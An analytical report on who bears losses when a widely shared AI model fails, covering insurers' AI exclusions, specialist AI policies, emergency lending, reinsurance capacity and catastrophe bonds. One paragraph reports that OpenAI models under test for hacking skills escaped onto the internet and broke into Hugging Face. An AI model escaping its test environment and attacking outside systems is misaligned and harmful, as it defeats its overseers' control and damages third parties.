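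Cover also depends on timing, because professional liability policies usually pay for claims that arrive while the policy is in force, whenever the mistake happened. If the agency's model made its errors in 2026 and the applicants sue in 2029, the claim falls under the 2029 policy. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2028 renewal, the agency could therefore lose cover for the 2026 errors.

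### How insurers are removing AI

Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since 1 January 2026 they have been able to add three ISO exclusions for generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The broadest, CG 40 47, applies to general liability policies and excludes injury, property damage and publishing harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the publishing harms, and CG 35 08 is for policies that cover only a firm's products and finished work.

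The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for directors' liability, errors and omissions and similar policies. It excludes claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. The agency could lose its cover if an applicant merely alleged that software had rejected her, even when a person had made the decision. Unlike ISO's forms, wording like Berkley's would apply to the agency's professional liability policy.

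State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites, and more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG obtained approval and said that it had no current plans to use it. The share of policies that contain an exclusion would therefore be a better measure of the gap in coverage than the approval rate.

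CSIS reproduces a grid from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count can make coverage look scarcer than it is, because a firm needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss, and some policies, such as general liability, aren't meant to cover losses like money stolen from a bank account. In the grid, injury, privacy breaches and hiring discrimination each still have at least one policy available. But an insurer can also cover a loss and put a low cap on the payment, called a sub-limit, which Regulation Tomorrow reports is starting to happen in cyber and professional policies.

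ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Existing policies may already have a gap, because some cover the acts of a "user". If that means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent acting on its own.

### The new AI policies

A few insurers now sell cover that explicitly names AI. Munich Re, which has done so since 2018, agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Armilla, which sells on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's, covers inaccurate output, underperformance and regulatory violations, up to $25m for each customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50m. Testudo, which started selling in January 2026, pays when a firm is sued over its use of generative AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June.

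These policies differ in how sellers assess risk and in what they cover. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that some sellers test the model, some review how the customer manages it, and others work from records of lawsuits. It also notes that claims are still sparse. A buyer can't easily compare prices when one policy pays for missed accuracy targets and another for lawsuits.

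Either limit is well above the agency's $10m. The harder problem is whether the policy applies when the provider is at fault. AXA XL's generative AI extension to its cyber policy, launched in October 2024, covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not firms that use a service such as ChatGPT. That excludes the agency and most other deployers.

Trout and colleagues go further and advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of upstream model providers. Their lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. The advice is sound for insurers, which would otherwise face the claims from a shared failure all at once. But the exclusion would remove the cover deployers most need in a shared-model failure. Insurers would also have to specify whether "failure" means only an outage or also a hidden flaw like the one in the agency's model.

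### The providers' own insurance

Providers have little insurance of their own. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI has cover of up to $300m for new AI risks. That would pay the $180m that 3,000 capped claims could cost, but it is 1% of $30bn. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that build leading models.

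OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers owned by the firm they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used them for some cyber and platform risks. A captive, which CSIS calls "a balance sheet partition", can set money aside before a loss and buy reinsurance, but most of the money still comes from the provider. A captive does not help deployers unless the provider also agrees to be liable to them.

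The caps apply only to customers, and some victims aren't customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested for hacking skills escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100m worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about it. A victim with no contract can sue for its full loss but usually has to prove fault. British law mostly treats AI as a service instead of a product, so an injured claimant must show negligence in an industry that has no settled standard of care.

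### Where the rest of the loss falls

Suppose the agency's professional policy pays up to $2m, and the provider pays the full $60,000. The table shows three outcomes in millions of dollars, leaving out bankruptcy costs. The specialist policy in the last column has a $25m limit and a $100,000 retention, covers discrimination, and does not exclude upstream failures.

| Who pays | The old policy pays | The insurer excludes AI | A specialist AI policy pays |
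| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Insurer | 2.00 | 0 | 9.84 |
| The agency's owners | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| Creditors, including the applicants | 4.94 | 6.94 | 0 |
| Total | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In the first two columns the agency is bankrupt. The applicants who won their claims are paid alongside its landlord, suppliers and unsecured lenders, after any bank that holds security over the agency's assets, so they bear part of the loss themselves. They may also sue the employers that relied on the agency's shortlists, which would move some of the loss to those firms and their insurers. In the class action Mobley v. Workday, job applicants sued Workday, whose software screens candidates, and did not name the company that built the model as a defendant.

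The specialist policy changes the outcome completely, but only if the agency bought it beforehand and its wording covers the loss. If the policy excludes failures at upstream suppliers, the outcome in the third column would be the same as in the second.

If all 3,000 firms in the shared failure were like the agency, with old policies that paid in full, insurers would pay $6bn of the $30bn, or 20%, the top of Parametrix's range for the insured share of the CrowdStrike loss. The providers would pay $180m, the firms' owners would lose $9bn, and creditors and claimants would lose nearly $15bn. A large company could absorb a $10m loss and stay in business, so the real split would depend on how many of the affected firms were small. CSIS cites a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that standard contracts shift liability from the big model sellers to small and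 medium-sized firms in the middle of the chain.

### Are the fears about insurability exaggerated?

Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance began as a tiny market and became a $16.6bn business in the United States. They also want courts and insurers to handle AI losses in separate categories, so that problems with one kind of claim need not jeopardize cover for another.

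For a loss at a single firm, the evidence mostly supports them. The agency's claims may well fit an existing policy, and the new policies have limits above $10m. Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400m or $500m loss from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

Abraham and Sharkey's draft dates from November 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect, but the exclusions don't refute their argument. Cyber insurance also began with exclusions, as insurers took computer losses out of ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them. There is also demand, since more than two-thirds of the corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. Their argument is weakest on speed, because cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and a firm that loses its silent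 cover at the next renewal may find nothing affordable to replace it.

The argument is much weaker for shared losses. Sorting claims into categories helps a court, but one flawed model could lead to hiring, medical and lending claims in the same year, and an insurer that sells several kinds of policy would have to pay them all. Kalinich estimated what insurers can bear, but warned that they can't afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

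The cyber insurance market offers some comfort because it survived the CrowdStrike outage, which hit many companies at once. CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to contain than AI losses, since a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that run the same software. But the market survived the outage partly because policy limits and waiting periods left most of the loss with the affected companies. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers could profit while deployers still bear most of a shared failure. The $16.6bn that Abraham and Sharkey cite as proof of the cyber market's success would cover only a little over half of the hypothetical $30bn loss, even if insurers paid out all of it.

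## Lending to firms that are short of cash

In the invented example, a loan could save Firm A, which was solvent but short of cash, but not Firm B, which legal claims against it had made insolvent. In normal times Firm A's bank would make the loan. In a crisis banks tend to hold on to their cash, partly because they can't tell quickly which customers are solvent, so a lender of last resort lends instead.

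### Bagehot's rule

The usual guide to this kind of lending is Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), which described how the Bank of England should behave in a panic. Later economists summarized his advice as lending freely to solvent borrowers, against good collateral, at a high interest rate.

A central bank can lend freely because it creates the money it lends, and people who know that cash is available have less reason to rush for it. Collateral is property that the lender can take and sell if the borrower doesn't repay. It also lets the lender skip a full examination of the borrower, which matters because valuing a government bond takes minutes but valuing a company may take weeks. Charging a high rate discourages firms that could borrow elsewhere and gives the others a reason to repay quickly.

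Bagehot was thinking of banks and merchants who held securities that traded in London every day. The hypothetical staffing agency has little to offer as collateral except office furniture and invoices its customers haven't paid. No central bank has the staff to value such things for thousands of firms, so central banks mostly lend to commercial banks and leave them to lend to ordinary companies.

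### What the law allows

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed used this power in the crisis of 2007 to 2009 to lend to financial firms other than banks, for the first time since the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020). Some of those loans rescued single companies, such as the insurer AIG, and Congress restricted the power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

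Under current US law, the Federal Reserve can set up an emergency lending programme only if at least five members of its board vote for it and the Treasury Secretary approves it first. The programme must be open to a broad class of borrowers and can't exist to save one company from bankruptcy, so the Fed could not set one up for a single failing AI provider. Borrowers must be solvent, provide security and show that they can't get adequate credit from other banks.

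The law counts a borrower as insolvent only if it is already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Federal Reserve (2015) added borrowers that have generally not paid their undisputed debts on time over the previous 90 days, and any others that it judges insolvent.

These tests could give the wrong answers for Firms A and B. Firm B isn't in bankruptcy, pays its ordinary bills, and probably disputes the claims against it, so it would pass unless the Fed looked more closely. Firm A is sound but might fail after a few weeks of missed payments.

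The Bank of England lends to banks, building societies, large investment firms and the clearing houses that stand between traders in financial markets. Since 2025 some insurers and pension funds have also been able to sign up to borrow against British government bonds if the market in those bonds breaks down. A retailer or a hospital group can't borrow from the Bank. In 2020 the Bank bought short-term debt from large companies, but on behalf of the Treasury, which promised to cover any losses.

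### What happened in 2020

The pandemic is the best test so far of lending to ordinary firms hit by a common shock. The Fed and the US government tried three methods.

| Programme | What it did | Amount | Who bore the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate bond facilities | Bought bonds that large companies had issued | $14.3bn | The Treasury, up to the money it put in |
| Main Street Lending Program | Bought 95% of each loan that a bank made to a small or midsize firm | $16.6bn | The Treasury, up to the money it put in, and the banks on their 5% |
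| Paycheck Protection Program | Guaranteed bank loans and forgave most of them | About $800bn | Taxpayers |

Congress gave the Treasury at least $454bn to support the Fed's lending, and the Treasury paid out $102.5bn of it, which would absorb losses before any reached the Fed. With that backing, the Fed could have done up to $1.95tn of business across nine facilities, according to *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The facilities did about $41bn, or 2% of that.

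The Fed's bond facilities helped mostly through the promise to lend, as Bagehot would have expected. The Fed announced them in March 2020, and companies sold record amounts of bonds to private investors that spring, before the Fed had bought any. One of the two facilities never made a purchase. The help went to firms large enough to sell bonds.

Main Street was meant for everyone else, and it was slow. The Fed announced it in April 2020, the first loans were made in July, and the programme closed in January 2021. It supported 1,830 loans, averaging about $9.6m. GAO found that by January 2026 borrowers had fully repaid 70% of them. Another 14% were still outstanding, most of them technically in default, and about 17% had caused losses. The programme sold some bad loans back to the banks that had made them, for about 50 cents per dollar owed.

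The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2026) shows that the Main Street programme's credit losses had reached about $2.1bn by the end of July 2026, nearly 13% of what the programme had put in. It also shows about $2.8bn of interest and fees from the loans, so the borrowers who paid have so far covered the losses on those who didn't, before running costs and the losses still to come. The programme finished repaying the Fed's own loan in January 2026. The Fed had returned about $100.5bn of the Treasury's $102.5bn by the end of September 2025. At the end of July 2026, the Main Street programme still held about $387m of Treasury money, including the earnings on it.

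That is a fairly good result for taxpayers, but many borrowers did badly. GAO found that higher interest rates were associated with lower odds of full repayment, and about 70% of the firms that still had a loan on its due date couldn't make the large final payment on time. Bagehot's high rate makes sense for a loan of a few weeks, but Main Street loans ran for five years, and rates rose sharply during that time. American Banker's *COVID loan program leaves some borrowers in a bind* reported borrowers' complaints that the programme's inflexible treatment of troubled loans could bankrupt viable companies. Some of the companies the programme was supposed to save did go bankrupt.

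The smallest borrowers, with revenue of $3.09m or less, repaid least often. The Main Street program accepted only firms that had been in sound condition before the pandemic, so firms that were already failing can't account for all of the poor repayment. Many borrowers had lost income that they never recovered, which a loan can't replace.

The Paycheck Protection Program dealt with lost income directly. Small firms took government-guaranteed loans from their banks, and the government forgave a loan if the firm spent it mostly on wages and kept its staff. It forgave more than 90% of the money. Because the loans were in effect grants paid out through banks, the program started quickly, and banks took the first applications a week after the law passed. That speed made the program poorly targeted. The economist David Autor and colleagues later estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money went to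 workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and that the rest went to owners, creditors and suppliers.

The Fed helped by lending to the banks that made these loans. At the end of July 2026, less than $16m of that lending was outstanding, and the Fed had earned about $471m from it and expected no losses. The cost of the rescue appeared in the federal budget rather than the Fed's accounts, because the government had guaranteed the banks' collateral.

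After a shared-model failure, the Fed could propose a new lending programme under section 13(3), but Congress would probably have to approve money to cover the losses. The law that closed the Fed's facilities at the end of 2020 also stopped the Treasury from using its standing emergency fund to back new versions of most of them, including Main Street.

### The 2023 bank rescues

When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the government rescued the customers instead of the banks. Many young technology companies kept their payroll money at SVB, in accounts holding far more than the $250,000 that federal deposit insurance covers. A long wait for that money would have put thousands of solvent companies in Firm A's position.

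On 12 March the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception for systemic risk, which allowed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to protect every deposit at the two banks. The banks' shareholders got no protection. On the same day the Fed offered other banks one-year loans against government bonds, and valued the bonds at face value although their market price had fallen. That was more generous than Bagehot's rule, because a bank could borrow more than its collateral would have sold for.

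The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of using this exception from the banking industry. In March 2024 the FDIC put the total loss from the two banks at $22.5bn, of which $19.2bn came from protecting uninsured deposits. Other banks must repay the second amount through a charge called a special assessment. As the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets, it lowered its estimate of that amount to $16.7bn as of 30 September 2025.

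About 110 banking groups pay the charge, out of nearly 4,400 insured institutions. According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), each group pays a percentage of the uninsured deposits it held at the end of 2022, leaving out the first $5bn. The rate was 0.0336% a quarter for seven quarters and 0.0297% for the eighth. A group with $25bn of uninsured deposits would therefore have paid about $6.7m in each of the first seven quarters on the $20bn above the threshold, and about $53m in total.

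By the end of 2025 the FDIC had collected $14.7bn and had $2.0bn still to collect, according to *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025). The last regular payment fell due on 30 March 2026. The final cost may be lower than $16.7bn, because that figure is based on the assumption that the FDIC will lose a $1.71bn claim by a trust representing creditors of SVB's former parent company. On 28 August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the FDIC could keep that money (Williams, 2026, *FDIC won't have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors*). The FDIC's law firm, ArentFox Schiff, says the judge found that the parent's officers had mismanaged the bank's risks and approved a $294m dividend shortly before it failed. If the ruling becomes final and the other estimates hold, the banks would get up to $1.71bn back through lower deposit insurance charges, reducing their cost to about $15bn.

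A scheme that covers AI failures could learn from the order of events. The government paid within days because the law already gave it the power to act and required it to charge the industry. Working out who owed what took more than three years, and the courts may not have finished with it, but depositors did not have to wait for the outcome.

### Which shared-model failures a loan can fix

The five kinds of shared-model failure affect a firm's accounts differently. The entries below are inferences for a typical firm that was financially sound before the failure.

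| Failure | Effect on the firm | Would a loan help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outage | Income stops for hours or days | Yes |
| Faulty update | Work is unusable until the provider reverses the update, and some customers want refunds | Usually |
| Exploited weakness | Urgent bills for repairs and lawyers, then claims over stolen data | With the bills, but not with large claims |
| Hidden error | Legal debts that build up over years | No, if they exceed what the firm is worth |
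| Withdrawal | Income stops until the firm has moved to another model | Yes, if it can move |

The invented online retailer from earlier loses access to its AI model for three days. It takes in $1m a day, half of which depends on the model, so it loses $1.5m. It owns $30m, including $1m in cash, and owes $20m, so its owners' stake is $10m before the outage. To keep things simple, suppose it saves nothing on costs and had expected to end the week with its $1m in cash intact after paying the bills. It is now $0.5m short on Friday and borrows that amount.

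| In $m | Before the outage | After Friday's bills, with the loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 1.0 | 0 |
| Stock, buildings and equipment | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| Debts | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Owners' stake | 10.0 | 8.5 |

The owners still bear the whole $1.5m. The loan only spares them the extra loss from a hurried sale. At a high rate of 10% a year, borrowing $0.5m for three months costs $12,500. If the retailer instead raised the money by selling stock at half price, it would give up goods worth $1m and lose $0.5m, which is 40 times as much.

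The retailer would pledge some of its stock, and a cautious lender would count that stock at perhaps half its value. This applies Bagehot's rule to an ordinary firm, and a bank that already knows the retailer could arrange the loan in an afternoon.

**Large legal liabilities.** The staffing agency has $8m in assets and owes $5m when it discovers that it also owes $10m to rejected job applicants. This example assumes that it has no insurance and leaves out the $60,000 that the provider might refund. A lender gives the agency a $2m loan at 10%, secured on its assets. Clients are leaving, so over the next year the agency spends the whole loan on wages, rent and lawyers.

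| In $m | Before the claims | After the claims | A year later, with the loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Secured loan and interest | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary debts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Applicants' claims | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Owners' stake | 3.0 | −7.0 | −9.2 |

Without the loan, the agency would go bankrupt at once, and its ordinary creditors and the applicants would share $8m against claims of $15m, or about 53 cents per dollar. With the loan, they wait a year and the lender takes its $2.2m first, which leaves them $5.8m, or about 39 cents per dollar. The lender loses nothing because its collateral was good, so the applicants and other ordinary creditors bear the loss from the agency's extra year.

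Good collateral protects the lender but doesn't prove that the loan is a good idea. A programme judged by repayment alone would count the agency as a success. The exception is a firm with strong profits and claims that fall due slowly. If the agency could earn $2m a year for a decade, its creditors might do better to let it keep trading and pay them in instalments, but they can agree to that in a bankruptcy court without a new state loan.

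Lending decisions are hard when nobody knows how long the outage will last. The retailer is a sound borrower on day three, but it loses $0.5m a day, so its $10m stake would be gone after twenty days, the length of the outage in the earlier example. Any further loans would then be covering losses. A lender has to decide in the first week, when even the provider may not know how long the repair will take. Short loans help because the lender can stop renewing them once the firm's stake is gone.

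A lending programme has to handle the number of loans as well as the total amount. If the 3,000 invented firms each needed $0.5m, the total would be only $1.5bn, a small fraction of what Main Street lent. But the programme would have to make 3,000 loans in one week, and Main Street made 1,830 in about six months. A central bank couldn't build such a programme during a three-day outage. The money would have to come from credit lines that firms had already arranged with their banks, while the central bank made sure that the banks didn't run short. A scheme could require firms to arrange these credit lines before joining. The credit lines would also need a limit, because firms that can count on a cheap loan have less reason to avoid the model that everyone else uses.

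### When the banks use the same model

All this assumes that the banks are working. Suppose the retailer's bank uses the failed model to check payments for fraud and to assess loan applications. The retailer still has money in its account, but it can't pay its staff or suppliers, and customers' card payments don't arrive. The bank has funds to lend but can't approve a loan quickly. Some of the unpaid staff and suppliers then run short of cash too, though they may never have used AI.

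Lending to banks, a central bank's usual tool, is of limited use when a shared AI model fails. The central bank can lend banks unlimited money, but it can't repair their software, and the cash doesn't help firms if their banks can't move it.

In November 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York left it paying for government securities that it couldn't pass on to the buyers, so money went out and none came in. The Fed lent it more than $20bn overnight against collateral, and the bank repaid the loan once the system worked again. The loan was a nearly perfect case of Bagehot's rule, but it was also an easy case because only one bank's systems had failed. If dozens of banks had the same fault on the same day, the Fed would be lending on a much larger scale, perhaps through systems that couldn't record the collateral.

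Hidden errors would cause damage more slowly. If many banks' models share a mistake, a sound firm that one bank wrongly turns away can't simply try another. A credit model could also be least reliable after a shared failure, when thousands of firms' accounts look strange for reasons unrelated to how well the firms are run.

How likely this is depends on how much work banks have handed to shared models and whether their staff could take it back for a week. Nobody has published a good measure of either. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the large economies, has come closest. It named dependence on a few outside suppliers as a key weakness in 2024, and in October 2025 it looked at how authorities could monitor that dependence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025).

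### What supervisors did in 2026

In June the FSB proposed twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI. According to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, ten cover governance and the development and use of models, and the last two cover cyber and technology risks and outside suppliers. The practices are a draft for consultation, and the FSB has no power to bind anyone.

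Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. *AI-Driven Cyber Risk Is Top Concern for Global Financial Stability, Watchdog Says* (Seers, 2026) reports that he called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system and said many countries had no system for managing the release of advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him linking the danger to "highly concentrated third-party service providers". According to the FSB's (2026) summary, he asked financial firms to make sure that they can recover from an attack and that their critical suppliers can withstand one.

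In the Fed's spring Financial Stability Report, 50% of market contacts named AI as a risk to US financial stability, up from 30% six months before, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026). The New York Fed had surveyed only about 20 people, so the number naming AI rose from roughly six to ten. Their worries also included high share prices and borrowing to build data centres, which have little to do with a model that stops working.

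Supervisors have been more specific in private. Three top US regulators, including the Fed, have asked banks whether they use Chinese-built AI, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control systems that act on their own. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have pressed banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear serious disruption sooner than before. Both accounts are from Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, which relied on six unnamed people. A senior executive at a large European bank told them of worries about major damage within six months.

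Better recovery plans are the right response to the risk that banks fail too, since most of the lending problem becomes manageable if a bank can process payments by other means for a week. But recovery planning has focused mostly on attacks. A provider's faulty update or a government order to withdraw a model could stop a bank's payments just as completely, and restoring the bank's own systems from a clean copy would not help if the missing part belonged to someone else.

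## Measuring how much insurers, reinsurers and bond investors can carry

A firm made insolvent by a shared-model failure needs money it doesn't have to repay. The main private sources are insurers, the reinsurers behind them and the investors who buy catastrophe bonds. Together they hold far more than the $30bn that the hypothetical failure would cost, but they have already promised most of that money to other people.

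### How reinsurance spreads a hurricane

Suppose a hurricane costs a Florida insurer $1bn (this example is also invented). The insurer bears the first $200m itself and has reinsured the other $800m with twenty companies around the world, which pay $40m each. One of the twenty has also sold $40m of cover in each of nine other regions, against disasters such as Japanese earthquakes and European windstorms. If each region has a 5% chance of a disaster in any year, and the disasters are unrelated, this reinsurer pays out $20m in an average year. Its 1-in-200 year brings three disasters, so it can hold $120m against the $400m it has promised. It also spreads losses over time by collecting premiums in quiet years and usually raising its prices after a bad one.

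Now suppose the ten contracts cover insurers in ten countries against the failure of one AI model, which again has a 5% chance of happening each year. The average yearly payout is still $20m. But when the model fails, all ten insurers claim, so the reinsurer needs the full $400m even though its contracts are spread around the world.

Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) warn in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, that losses from generative AI can reach many types of insurance at once, whereas a hurricane mostly produces property claims. Leung and colleagues point to another difference. A storm comes from outside, and its damage rises with something measurable, such as wind speed, but nobody has an equivalent scale for a bad model update.

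Reinsurers can still take some of this risk cheaply. If the reinsurer in the example adds one $40m AI contract to its ten disaster contracts, its loss in a 1-in-200 year stays at $120m, because model failures are unrelated to the weather. If it adds ten such contracts on the same model, that loss rises to $440m. Private capacity for shared-model failures would therefore have to come from many reinsurers that each take a small share. Each would need to know how much of the risk it already holds, which silent cover makes hard to find out.

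### The criteria of insurability

Insurers have long judged new risks against lists of conditions. The best-known list comes from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Leung and colleagues reduce it to six criteria and apply them to firms' dependence on a single model.

| Criterion | Verdict | Their reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Policyholders can't predict or choose the date |
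| Insurers can assess how likely and how large losses are | Partly met | Providers publish their outage histories, but serious failures are rare |
| Losses are independent | Not met | Every firm that uses the failed model suffers at the same time |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Not met | The number of firms using the model is large and growing |
| Buyers and insurers can agree on a premium | Not met | A price that reflected the whole shared loss would be more than buyers would pay |
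| Policyholders don't bring the loss on themselves | Largely met | They have no control over the provider |

The verdict on independence is hard to dispute, but some of the others are less certain. An insurer can cap its loss by writing a limit into every policy, so the fourth criterion fails more for the market as a whole than for any one contract. The verdict on the premium depends on the numbers used. In the earlier calculation, each of the 10,000 firms would pay $315,000 a year against an average loss of $100,000, which is expensive but not absurd. The last verdict looks too generous, because a deployer can't stop its provider from failing but does decide whether to keep a working backup.

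Jia and colleagues assess generative AI in general against nine criteria. Five are actuarial, meaning they concern the losses themselves and what the insurer can know about them. All of the worst ratings fall in this group. The other four criteria cover prices, coverage limits, public policy and the law. In their summary, they single out three problems: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and insurers knowing less than their customers about how those customers manage AI. They call the ratings subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion.

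The two assessments agree about the largest possible loss but seem to conflict about customers' behaviour, mostly because they cover different risks. For example, a staffing agency can hide from its insurer how carelessly it checks a model's output, but it can't hide or cause an outage at the provider. Jia and colleagues also have no separate criterion for independence, so their ratings reveal little about the main obstacle to insuring a shared model, which is that its users' losses aren't independent.

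Leung and colleagues say they would be proved wrong by a serious failure at a provider that caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market. The CrowdStrike outage came close, although it involved a security company, and insurers paid only a small part of the loss.

### $800bn, most of it already promised

The broker Aon puts global reinsurer capital at a record $800bn on 30 June 2026 (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). That total includes $144.5bn of alternative capital, which pension funds, hedge funds and other outside investors put into catastrophe bonds and similar deals. Aon's competitor Gallagher Re puts alternative capital at $147bn, up $12bn in six months (Gallin, 2026, *Alternative capital rose 9% in H1'26 to record $147bn*).

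The two brokers are much further apart on the total. ProgramBusiness' *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (2026) gives $648bn for the end of 2025. Aon's *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026) implies about $785bn for the same date, based on the first-quarter rise it reports. The $137bn gap is more than four times the invented $30bn shock. It probably comes from different definitions, since Gallagher Re counts only capital "dedicated" to reinsurance.

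The $30bn shock is less than 4% of reinsurers' capital on Aon's total, but reinsurers hold that capital to back existing promises to cover storms, earthquakes, factories and lives. The reinsurer in the example needs its $120m whether or not it sells any AI cover. A reinsurer also can't use up all its capital on one event, because regulators and rating agencies expect it to be able to pay for the next hurricane too. So each company limits what it is willing to lose in a single event, and the limit will be low for an event that nobody can model well.

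Nobody publishes those limits for AI. If, for example, every reinsurer in the world were willing to lose 1% of its capital in one shared-model failure, together they would provide $8bn, a little over a quarter of the $30bn. Assuming 1% is optimistic, because many reinsurers don't cover cyber or technology risks at all.

Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50bn and virtually none for larger ones. On that view, the $30bn shock would get only limited cover. They think that by 2030 a large company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover, up from tens of millions now, if the industry first builds shared data, standards and catastrophe models. Larger policies would help individual firms more than they would help pay 3,000 claims at once.

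Conditions for raising the money are unusually good. Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026) describes one of the strongest buyer's markets in a decade, although the rating agencies Fitch and Moody's have warned about risks. Reinsurers with spare capital have a reason to look for new business, so the main limit on AI cover today is a lack of confidence in the estimates.

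An AI failure could also damage reinsurers' investments. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A failure bad enough to shake confidence in AI would probably push down those companies' shares. Insurers would lose capital just as claims arrived, and even those that had never sold an AI policy would suffer losses.

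### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond brings in money that nobody has already promised elsewhere. Suppose a reinsurer wants $100m of extra cover for three years.

1. The reinsurer, known as the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal.
2. Investors buy $100m of bonds from the vehicle, which keeps their cash as collateral in safe assets such as US Treasury bills.
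3. The sponsor pays a coupon, here 12% or $12m a year, which works like an insurance premium. The investors also receive the interest on the collateral.
4. If an event meets the trigger, the vehicle pays some or all of the $100m to the sponsor, and the investors lose that amount.
5. If no such event happens, the investors get their $100m back after three years, and the sponsor has paid $36m for cover that it never used.

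The sponsor doesn't have to worry that whoever owes it money will go bankrupt, because the cash is already in the vehicle. This also makes the bonds expensive, because each dollar of cover ties up a dollar of cash, while the reinsurer in the hurricane example held $120m against $400m of promises. Investors accept the risk partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, so when a bond fails, the rest of their portfolio is usually fine.

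By the middle of 2025 investors held more than $50bn of catastrophe bonds, nearly all covering natural disasters. In January 2023 the London insurer Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond, a private deal worth $45m. These are the main cyber bonds issued in the first two years.

| Sponsor | Bonds | Size | What triggers payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beazley | Three private deals, 2023 | $81.5m | Beazley's own losses from a cyber catastrophe, above $300m |
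| Axis | Long Walk Re, 2023 | $75m | Axis's own losses from one event |
| Chubb | East Lane Re VII, 2023 | $150m | Chubb's own losses from one event |
| Swiss Re | Matterhorn Re, 2023 | $50m | The whole industry's losses from one event |
| Hannover Re | Cumulus Re, 2023 | $13.75m | A sufficiently long cloud outage |
| Beazley | Three PoleStar Re bonds, 2023 to 2024 | $510m | Beazley's own losses from one event |

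They add up to about $880m, or 3% of the $30bn, and they were never all in force at once. Trout and colleagues put catastrophe bonds at about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market. The bonds in force during the CrowdStrike outage paid nothing because insured losses were too small to trigger them.

The bonds tied to the sponsor's own losses could pay out after an AI failure that caused enough cyber claims. None of them was designed for a biased hiring model, whose victims would claim under other policies. Hannover Re's bond is the most similar to cover for an AI outage, and it is the smallest of the group.

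### Proposals for AI bonds

No AI catastrophe bond had appeared by June 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. They blame the lack of an accepted trigger for payment, since a payout triggered by an outage or the withdrawal of a faulty update may not match insurers' losses. They list six possible arrangements for sharing the risk of a provider's failure and expect bonds to be the fifth to form, just before a government backstop.

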